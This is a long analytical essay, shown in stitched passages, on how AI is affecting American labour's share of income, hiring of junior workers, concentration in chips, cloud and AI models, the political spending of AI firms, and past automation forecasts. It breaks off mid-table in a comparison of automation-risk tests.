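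The same respondents were more worried about others' jobs than their own. A tenth thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60 percent. Early-career workers gave the highest estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could do.

The more serious threat to skill is probably that juniors never acquire it. One company in Anthropic's interviews decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now query the databases themselves. Neely objects that analysts learn what to doubt by writing and defending those queries. At law firms in the study, junior and senior lawyers reviewed AI drafts together so that the juniors could still develop judgement. The company and the law firms had the same kind of software, so the technology doesn't make the loss of training inevitable.

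### Which predictions fit?

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Which theories it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers' wages fall | Fewer young people hired; little change in pay | None, since all four families predict a fall |
| Machines refill the reserve army | No extra unemployment among exposed workers by early 2026; harder entry for the young | Marxian theory, slightly |
| Managers gain control over work | Closer monitoring at some firms; more autonomy for experienced staff at others | Marxian and institutional theories, in part |
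| Skill falls where AI takes expert tasks | Mixed by occupation, mostly from projections | Task-based models |
| Strong unions protect workers | No effect on Danish workers, but little on existing American workers either | Not yet tested |

The wage result is hard to interpret because it leaves out the people most affected. Someone who never gets a first job as a programmer and works in a shop for less pay has lost income, but isn't counted in a comparison of programmers' wages. To measure this loss, researchers would have to follow graduates who trained for exposed occupations and never entered them.

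Standard growth models fit the small change in total employment reasonably well, but they would have predicted it without AI too. Institutional theory has the least direct evidence, although its claim about who should get the ten hours a week is the clearest. Collective bargaining is widespread in Denmark and not in the United States, but the Danish and American studies cover different years, tools and age groups. A fair test would use the same payroll method in both countries to check whether Danish employers have also stopped hiring 23-year-olds.

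## Is income moving from workers to owners as AI spreads?

Payroll studies can miss income that moves to owners without anyone losing a job. If an employee produces a fifth more with AI for the same pay, the gain goes to the firm's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. The effect on workers as a group appears only in the national accounts.

### Two American measures

Labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous quarter's 52.8 percent was also a record low when the bureau announced it. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026).

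Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, which is all the income that production in the country generates, in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department data reported in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The department's annual figures, which the Federal Reserve's data service republishes in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, begin at 49.5 percent in 1929 and have never been below half since. Corporate profits rose by $206.0 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384.0 billion in the second, according to the department's Bureau of Economic Analysis in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

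The two measures differ because the Labor Department's leaves out government, nonprofits and housing, and assigns the self-employed wages for their own work, as the World Socialist Web Site (2026) explains. These choices partly offset each other. Government agencies and nonprofits spend most of their income on pay, so leaving them out lowers labor's share. Housing income is mostly rent, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves, so leaving it out raises the share. The table uses invented round numbers to show how the two measures can differ for the same economy.

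| | Income | Employees' pay | Wages credited to the self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75 | 36.5 | 3 |
| Government and nonprofits | 15 | 13.1 | |
| Housing | 10 | 0 | |
| Whole economy | 100 | 49.6 | |

The Commerce method gives 49.6 percent (49.6 ÷ 100) and the Labor Department method gives 52.7 percent (39.5 ÷ 75). A second Labor Department series, in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, puts labour's share at 67.7 percent for 2000, almost four points above Crosby's figure. It is therefore safe to compare each series only with its own past.

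Revisions are also large enough to matter. The bureau first estimated 54.1 percent for early 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, and later cut that to 53.7. The Commerce figure for 2024 was revised from 51.9 to 51.4 percent within nine months.

The fall in labour's share over the past year is probably real, because other figures in the same release are consistent with it. Output per hour rose by 2.4 percent, while hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent after consumer price inflation. If consumer prices and the price of output rose equally fast, labour's share should have fallen by about 1.7 percent of its level (1.007 ÷ 1.024). The bureau's index of labour's share, in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, fell by 1.6 percent.

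### How far below the trend?

In a November speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr said that labor's share of US national income stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the fall, he said, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. A forecaster who ignored AI would therefore have expected a new record low. The share is evidence about AI only if it is lower than the old trend would have made it.

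I fitted a straight line to the Commerce figures for 2001 to 2022, the last year before chatbots were widely used, and extended it. The line falls by 0.14 points a year.

| | Trend line | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52.3% | 51.7% | −0.6 |
| 2023 | 52.2% | 51.5% | −0.7 |
| 2024 | 52.0% | 51.4% | −0.6 |
| 2025 | 51.9% | 50.9% | −1.0 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 51.7% | 49.6% | −2.1 |

The share was already below the line when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the gap hardly changed for two years. It widened in 2025 and 2026, when AI agents spread and spending on data centres soared. The 2.1-point shortfall is unusual, since the largest in the earlier period was 1.4 points, in 2012. But the share was almost as far from the line in 2020, when it was 2.0 points above it.

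The size of the gap depends on the trend line. A line from the 2001 figure to the 2019 figure gives a gap of 2.5 points, and one from 2001 to 2022 gives 1.2. The Labor Department's measure gives a smaller gap. Its index implies a share of about 56 percent at the end of 2019. A line from 63.9 percent in early 2000 through that point reaches about 53 percent by now, so the latest reading is less than a point below trend. This calculation is rough because the 2000 figure comes from an older release.

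The decline over these decades was also uneven, with labour's share falling steeply in the 2000s and then levelling off. The Labor Department's index was 98.3 in the spring of 2014 and 99.6 at the end of 2019, and the Penn World Table, an academic database that FRED also carries, shows American labour's share roughly flat after 2009. A forecaster who expected the flat stretch to continue would have missed the latest reading by more than three points on either measure.

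Even if AI caused the whole 2.1-point gap on the Commerce measure, it would account for less than a third of the 6.9-point fall since 2001.

### Did machines take over the work?

In the task-based model, labour's share falls in proportion to the share of tasks that machines take over. A 2.1-point fall would mean machines had taken over about 4 percent of all paid work (2.1 ÷ 51.7). That is hard to reconcile with the Census survey in which almost all firms said AI had not changed their employment.

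Displacement can happen without layoffs, however. Over the past year nonfarm businesses raised output by 2.6 percent while hours worked rose only 0.2 percent. Firms meeting new demand with software instead of new hires would produce this pattern, but so would any other source of productivity growth.

Factory automation probably did not cause the latest fall. Manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year, and labour cost per unit rose by 5.2 percent. The productivity gains came from the rest of the economy, including the office and information industries where people use AI most.

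### Krugman's argument about investment

The economist Paul Krugman thinks AI can hurt workers even if it never does their jobs. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that data centres are crowding out investment in almost every other sector, especially housing and manufacturing. A given amount of capital employs far more people in a factory, an office building or even a distribution centre than in a data centre, so moving investment into AI lowers the demand for labour. He expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

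This is close to Ricardo's example, but it doesn't require total output to fall. Krugman opens *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026) with Ricardo's change of mind.

The crowding-out mechanism seems sound but slow. Suppose data centres divert investment worth 2 percent of GDP a year in an economy whose capital is worth two and a half years of output. After two years, other sectors have 1.6 percent less capital than they otherwise would. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula used earlier, pay is then about 0.6 percent lower. If the data centres make up the lost output, a labour share of 50 percent falls by about 0.3 points after two years, and by about 1.6 points if the diversion continues for ten. Crowding out could matter a great deal by the mid-2030s, but it can't explain much of a gap that opened in under two years.

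Recent investment figures partly support Krugman. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), describes very strong AI investment alongside weak housing construction, but higher interest rates hurt housebuilding whatever their cause. Hamilton also notes that much of the AI spending went on imports. A country that imports more than it exports has to finance the difference from abroad, so data centres built with foreign chips draw less on American savings than Krugman suggests.

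His argument predicts that if the data-centre boom ended, investment should return to houses and factories, and the demand for labour should recover. The task-based model doesn't predict this recovery, because tasks that machines had already taken over would not return to workers.

### Profits of chip and cloud firms

The superstar-firm mechanism may also apply to the suppliers of AI. Suppose chip and cloud companies pay 25 percent of their income to workers and everyone else pays 55 percent. If these companies grow from 5 to 8 percent of the economy, workers' share of national income falls from 53.5 to 52.6 percent.

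An investment boom also raises profits because a chip maker records its profit when it sells the chip, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Total profits therefore run high while spending is growing and fall back as depreciation builds up. Kalecki's equation for profits gives the same result. Across all nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the past year, while labour cost per unit fell 0.8 percent. Those totals include the chip and cloud firms but don't report them separately.

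Both official measures count depreciation as part of capital's income, so the wearing out of chips will not restore labour's measured share and could make the loss look larger than it is. If depreciation rose from 16% to 17% of income while pay fell from 50.9% to 49.6%, labour's measured share would fall by 1.3 points, but its share of income after depreciation would fall by only 0.8 points.

The asset manager PIMCO expects the AI boom to push prices up for now, but thinks the pressure could reverse later if less of the income reaches workers and consumers, which would weaken demand. This resembles a much milder form of Milanovic's worry about who will buy the output.

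### Weaker bargaining since the pandemic

In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) reports that employers briefly struggled to find staff during the pandemic, but workers' bargaining position has worsened since. He quotes JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations is high by historical standards and moved to a new level around the pandemic.

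The timing of that move makes it hard to blame AI alone. On the Commerce measure, labour's share fell from 53.3 percent in 2019 to 51.7 percent in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT existed. The following drop, from 51.7 to 49.6 percent, was only slightly larger. Weak bargaining also doesn't obviously explain the timing, since the fall sped up in 2025 and 2026. The two causes could easily reinforce each other, because the threat of automation can hold down pay before anyone buys the software.

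### Europe, Denmark and individual firms

The best direct evidence on AI and the labour share comes from Europe and covers the years before chatbots. In a 2025 paper, Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini compared European regions from 2000 onward by how many AI inventions they produced. Each doubling of a region's AI innovation went with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percent in its labour share. They estimated that AI had lowered the share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points in total, from an average of 52 percent. High- and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower pay.

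Even the top of that range is about a seventh of the American gap. The comparison is rough because the regions that invent AI are often not the ones that use it, and today's systems can do far more than those in the study.

The Danish chatbot study's estimates imply a fall in the labour share, though the study did not measure it. Suppose 41 percent of workers use AI, as in the American survey, and use the 3 percent of working time it saves them to produce more. If 5 percent of the gain went to pay, a labour share of 50 percent would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. That is an upper bound for tools of that generation, because some workers spend the saved time on leisure.

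In a 2025 paper, Menaka Hampole and three colleagues studied American firms using data from before 2024. Demand fell for occupations whose tasks AI could do, relative to other occupations in the same firm. But firms that used AI became more productive and hired more people overall, which nearly offset the displacement, so total employment barely changed. Labour's share of income could still fall with employment steady.

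The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2024 that labour's share of world income fell by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and then stayed flat. The fall suggests that the pandemic years hurt workers well beyond the United States. We can learn little about AI from the flat years that followed, because the US gap didn't widen until 2025.

### Do the figures favour any theory?

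Only the simplest growth models predict a constant labour share, which is the one forecast the record clearly contradicts. The other three families of theory all predicted that the share would fall, each under its own condition.

Whether a theory could have beaten the trend depends on the measure. On the Commerce figures, the trend line missed by 2.1 points. Anyone who in 2022 had forecast a fall by now of up to four points beyond the trend would have come closer, even without a detailed theory. On the Labor Department's figures, the trend line drawn from 2000 through 2019 was almost exactly right, and hardly any theorist could have improved on it.

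The return on capital is high, which fits the institutional forecast better than Marx's forecast of a decline. A Marxist can reply that the decline comes after the boom, but this reply would be more convincing if it included a date.

Industry figures would help more, because displacement should lower labor's share of income most in industries that use AI heavily. If the share has fallen mainly among firms that sell chips and computing power, then most of the shift in income toward owners comes from supplying the AI boom, and it could shrink if customers stop buying.

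## Who owns AI, and does ownership bring political power?

If the suppliers of the AI boom are taking a growing share of American income, it matters who they are and who owns them. Chatbots depend on a chain of companies. Some make the memory and machinery for AI chips, others design the chips, cloud companies buy the chips in bulk, and laboratories such as OpenAI rent the cloud companies' computers to train and run models.

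### Chips, cloud computing and models

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured these markets on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The score for AI chips below is a minimum because it counts only the leading firm's share.

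| Market | Largest firm's share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 29% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chips | 86% | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins a chip to its memory | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

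Nvidia dominates AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC dominates packaging, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Controlling a market like these doesn't always bring much income. If a metal makes up 0.01 percent of a chip's cost, doubling the metal's price raises the chip's cost by only 0.01 percent. But a manufacturer that can't get the metal can't make the chip. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Nvidia can also withhold something its customers need, and it can earn a large income as well because chips are a large part of what a data centre costs.

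The cloud score is also a minimum, because it counts only the three largest firms. It is the sum of the squares of the percentage market shares that Amazon (29), Microsoft (20) and Google (13) held in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). If ten firms shared the other 38 percent equally, the score would rise only to about 1,550. The big three's combined share had risen from 61 to 63 percent in two years. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in the year to the third quarter of 2026, Google gained three percentage points and Amazon lost three, while quarterly spending grew from $107 billion to $168 billion.

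The score for models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models, and it measures use instead of revenue. Revenue may be more concentrated. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, and four equal firms would score 2,500. Their exact shares are hard to establish without audited accounts from the laboratories.

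Few AI laboratories own the computers they use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Among laboratories, OpenAI used the most, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, followed by Google DeepMind at 1.6 million and Anthropic at 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These usage estimates have wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity.

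Cloud companies have some power over the AI developers that rent computing from them. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was also building rival models. By 2026 Microsoft was no longer the exclusive supplier, and OpenAI also sold its models through Google's cloud. The cloud companies also have some power over Nvidia, since its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Google already runs about three-quarters of its AI computing on chips it designed itself. This is what Galbraith called countervailing power, but it operates between giant companies and does not give workers a larger share.

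### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give the main argument that ownership of AI tends to concentrate. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while answering one more question costs little. This creates economies of scale, because the firm with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can edit a letter, plan a holiday and find errors in a program.

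Spending on computing power for leading models has grown about threefold a year. Suppose each laboratory must spend $1 billion a year on training, and customers together pay $10 billion a year more than the models cost to run. If the laboratories split the market equally, it can support ten of them. Whether it can still support ten a few years later depends on whether the market grows as fast as training spending.

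| | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost per laboratory | $1 billion | $9 billion | $81 billion |
| Laboratories supported if the market doubles each year | 10 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Laboratories supported if the market triples each year | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Korinek and Vipra left open which would grow faster. So far, revenue seems to be keeping up. According to Timcke, Anthropic's annual revenue had grown from $5 billion to $47 billion by mid-2026, while OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing power to about $50 billion in 2026. Revenue is a poor measure of what is left after running costs, but these figures don't suggest that the market can support fewer laboratories than before.

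Their second mechanism is an "intelligence feedback loop". A laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one faster and so extend its lead. In the extreme case, a model that improves itself without human help could give its owner a monopoly. They add that such market concentration would probably become an unprecedented accumulation of economic and political power.

Korinek and Vipra also list forces that work against market concentration. A person gains little from other people's use of the same chatbot, unlike on a social network, so the network effects that made Facebook dominant are weak for chatbots. User data helps, but the economist Joshua Gans has shown that laggards can catch up if each extra piece of data adds less than the last. Korinek and Vipra have already had to revise their account of the market once. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's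 GPT-4 was far ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months.

### Can open-weight models limit concentration?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough computers can run those models. A laboratory can't charge much more than its rivals if customers can get a nearly equivalent open model for the cost of running it. How much this limits prices depends on how close the open models are in quality to the laboratory's own.

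Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each major open-weight model trailed the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. If the feedback loop were already running strongly, this gap should be widening, and it isn't. But laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a leader that uses its best model only in-house could be pulling ahead without showing up in the data.

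Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. Since closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5). Open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends held. Mozilla campaigns for open source, and I would not expect both trends to hold that neatly. Its report also finds that the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the closed leader.

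Open weights are only a limited check on ownership, because someone still has to own the computers that run the models. If competition drives the price of models towards the cost of running them, much of the remaining profit goes to the cloud companies and Nvidia. Customers also depend on a few developers' willingness to keep publishing. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the frontier in December, compared with 93 days for Kimi, which is made by Moonshot, a company whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Governments could also ban open weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

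### Users and shareholders

Competition among developers doesn't guarantee that the gains from using AI spread evenly. In a 2024 study that Barr cites, Tania Babina and three colleagues used résumés and job advertisements to measure how much American firms invested in AI workers during the 2010s. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by developing new products. Most of this growth occurred in firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

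These results come from before ChatGPT, when a firm had to hire specialists and own a lot of data to use AI. Now a small shop can subscribe to the same model as its largest competitor, which could reverse the pattern. But in the Census survey, AI use is still more common in large firms, which can more easily afford to reorganise around it.

Shareholders are the most concentrated group of the three. Barr cites the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, in which the richest 10 percent of American households hold 59 percent of all wealth, the richest 0.1 percent hold 15 percent and the poorer half hold less than 3 percent. Ownership of publicly traded shares is even more unequal. By the ownership figures Trammell and Patel cite, if AI added $10 trillion to the value of these shares, each household in the top 1 percent would gain about $4 million on average and each household in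 the poorer half about $1,500. For the same reason, a fall in AI share prices narrows wealth gaps.

Ordinary investors have owned only a small share of the two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, and mostly indirectly. When OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic. A pension fund with shares in Microsoft, Google and Amazon therefore owns a little of both laboratories.

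Suppliers also invest in their customers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most connections. Their map shows loops in which a company could invest in a customer that then buys its products, which may inflate both companies' apparent value. The amounts invested are often unclear. In February 2026 one outlet reported a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another reported that a deal for about $20 billion was near. Because the search began from 36 model developers and relied on press coverage, the map probably makes famous companies look more central than they are.

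Ten competing laboratories owned by the same shareholders would charge customers less than a monopoly would, but whatever profits remained would go to the same people. Competition policy can therefore reduce concentration among developers while doing little about concentration among owners.

### What has AI money bought in politics?

Market power gives a company the means and a motive to seek political power, as the economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017. AI companies have plenty of both. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta reported spending $24.4 million in 2024, although much of that had nothing to do with AI.

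Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group favours light national rules over state laws, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs of its own. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stricter rules.

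A simple Marxian account, in which owners act together to protect their common interests, doesn't predict that one AI company will pay to defeat another's preferred policy. Such conflict is a problem only for the crudest version of Marx's theory, since Marx knew that capitalists fight one another. It fits institutional theory better, because rules benefit some owners and harm others.

The AI industry's political spending has not always bought results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway, but with the maximum fine for a first violation cut to $1 million, from $10 million in the version the legislature passed.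 That looks like a compromise between organised companies and organised opponents in which the companies got much of what they wanted.

### Data centres and the 2026 midterms

Voters notice a data centre more easily than a falling labour share. Data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. A new power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, so supply can't respond quickly and residents worry about their bills.

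The opposition has won several victories. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion of projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In November 2025, Georgia's voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about power bills. In the summer of 2026, Elon Musk's xAI agreed with Mississippi regulators to remove its temporary gas turbines by July 2027.

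Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. Reuters reported that month, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, that investors feared the result would slow data-centre construction. Investors evidently expected the winners to act on the backlash, but that isn't evidence of how many people voted because of it. The president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives in all but two midterms since the Second World War, so a forecaster who ignored AI would also have predicted Democratic gains. The local fights are better evidence that AI has changed politics.

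### State laws and Amodei's plan

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

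Galbraith's theory fits these laws fairly well, since opposition grew along with the companies. But the laws deal with accidents and misuse. They don't affect who owns the models, how much workers earn or whether an employer must negotiate before using AI, so an AI company could obey all of them while its share of national income doubled.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter national rules that would require laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which regulated companies shape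 the rules to suit themselves.

Sacks has a point about fixed costs. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10 percent for one with $500 million. An exemption for smaller companies, like the one in the RAISE Act, would reduce this problem, but companies just above the threshold would still face it.

The waiting period is harder to explain as capture. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model in early December, so if only American laboratories paused for 90 days, Chinese competitors could close most of the gap. A company looking only for protection from rivals would hardly ask for that, but it might ask for a rule that binds everyone. Marx described a similar case in *Capital*, in which 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Wedgwood, petitioned in 1863 for a law limiting child labour because competition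 stopped any one of them from cutting hours alone. Amodei's request is therefore consistent with Marx's view of competition, though Marx would have expected little from the state until workers also pushed for such a rule.

### Union contracts

Unions have won their clearest limits on AI where they were already strong. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI, must tell them when material they receive comes from AI, and can't use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The same year, film and television actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. Dockworkers on the American east coast struck for three days in October 2024 and then won a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment.

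These contracts support power-resources theory, which predicts that organised workers will keep more of the gains. They also fit the rents model, in which well-paid jobs are the most attractive to automate, so unions representing those workers have the most to lose. But few American private-sector employees belong to unions, and junior programmers and customer-service workers usually have nobody to negotiate for them.

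The writers' contract also barely addresses ownership. It protects pay and credit for work that people still do. The guild reserved the right to object to studios training AI on its members' scripts, but won no share of the income from the models.

### Public stakes and shared ownership

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that large companies give 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in their own shares, to a fund for all adult citizens. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975^10).

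The fund's payments would still not replace wages. If the companies were worth $10 trillion and paid out 4 percent of that a year, the fund would receive about $90 billion a year, or roughly $330 for each American adult. The payment would be much larger if AI multiplied the companies' value, which is the case the plan was meant for. The fund therefore works mainly as insurance against the extreme outcome that Trammell and Patel describe, and it is cheapest to start before that outcome is certain, while share prices are lower.

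Governments have already bought stakes in technology companies for other reasons. In August 2025 the American government converted grants to the chip maker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent. The government wanted domestic chip production and paid no dividend to citizens, but the deal showed that a Republican administration would accept partial public ownership of a large company.

A government can also own a model instead of shares in a company. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. This protects access, since nobody can withdraw the model, but does little for income because a free model earns no profit to share. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing a rule from electricity regulation that would leave ownership private but require a laboratory to serve similar customers on the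 same terms.

### Germany and China

Germany gives workers more say over how employers use AI. Since 2021, employers have had to tell works councils about planned uses of AI in good time, and a council can bring in an outside AI expert at the employer's expense. Councils also have a qualified veto over technology that monitors staff. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to let a works council stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own browser accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed and so could not monitor them.

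Organised creators have also had some success there. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI, and a Munich court held the company directly liable for copyright infringement in both training and output. If higher courts agree, composers could claim part of the income from AI, the kind of legal change in property that Commons described. In the United States, music publishers have sued Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs.

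German institutions affect control over work and perhaps some royalties, but have much less effect on who owns AI. The largest owners of computing power are American, and German works councils can't bargain over the dividends of companies such as Microsoft.

In China the state has more power over AI's owners than they have over the state. Regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, in November 2020, and fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the next year. Alibaba still became one of the country's leading AI developers. Workers have no independent unions, because the law allows only one official federation. Beijing has promoted AI while controlling its owners, as Acemoglu's political losers model would suggest for rulers who want to stay in power but face rivals abroad.

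China's rulers don't control everything their AI companies need. ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, if Washington allowed the sales. Washington can cut China off from chips and Beijing can cut the United States off from minerals, and neither power comes from owning shares.

### Who would have expected this?

The table compares these events with each theory's predictions. Growth models don't forecast politics, so the earlier scoring rule gives them the trend forecast on political questions.

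| Event | Marxian | Institutional | Growth model or trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies' share of computing power rises from 63 to 71 percent | Expected | Expected where competition law is weak | No forecast from the model; the trend towards larger firms continues |
| Open-weight models stay within months of the leaders | Expected for a while, before a shake-out | Depends on law | Expected, since the models assume competition |
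| AI owners spend heavily on elections | Expected | Expected | Expected from the trend in business spending |
| AI owners fund opposing sides | Not expected in simple versions | Expected when rules favour some owners over others | No forecast |
| States regulate AI safety despite industry money | Possible as a concession | Expected if opponents organise | Probably not expected |
| Unions win limits on AI only where they were strong | Expected that workers organise, not that so few do | Expected | Expected from the trend in membership |
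| China's rulers restrain AI owners | Difficult to explain if the state serves owners | Expected | Expected from the trend |

Institutional theory does best here, partly because it makes more conditional predictions and the conditions were already visible in union membership and in Chinese law. Its weakest result is on state regulation, because Acemoglu expects owners to entrench themselves and Galbraith expects opponents to organise, so one of them was likely to be right whatever New York did. A law that takes something from AI's owners, such as a tax paid in shares or a right to bargain over the time AI saves, would be a better test. Galbraith's theory implies that pressure for such laws should grow with the companies' profits, while Acemoglu's implies that the companies' ability to stop them should grow too.

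## Which dated forecasts have come due, and how did they do?

Acemoglu's expectation about AI's owners and Galbraith's about their opponents have no deadline, so nobody can show yet that either is wrong. Other forecasters gave a number or a date, and some of those dates have passed.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two". Other researchers soon applied their automation-risk scores to Britain, Germany, Japan and 40 developing countries.

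The evidence behind the figure was thin, as Coelli and Borland explain in *Behind the headline number* (2019). Frey and Osborne met machine-learning experts at a workshop in Oxford and labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, apparently after reading short official job descriptions. They labelled 37 as automatable, including accountants and auditors. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine job characteristics, such as originality and manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations. They classed jobs as high risk if their occupation scored 70 percent or more. A cut-off of 50 percent would have put 64 percent of jobs at high risk, and a cut-off of 90 percent would have put 31 percent there.

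Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with employment from 2013 to 2018. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Michael Handel looked at 27 occupations that well-known writing on automation had used as examples. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, matched Frey and Osborne's scores to 70 occupations and followed them from 2019 to 2024.

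| Test | Period | Jobs in the threatened occupations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS (Handel) | 2008–18 | +7.5% | +6.6% in all occupations |
| Coelli and Borland | 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% in other occupations |
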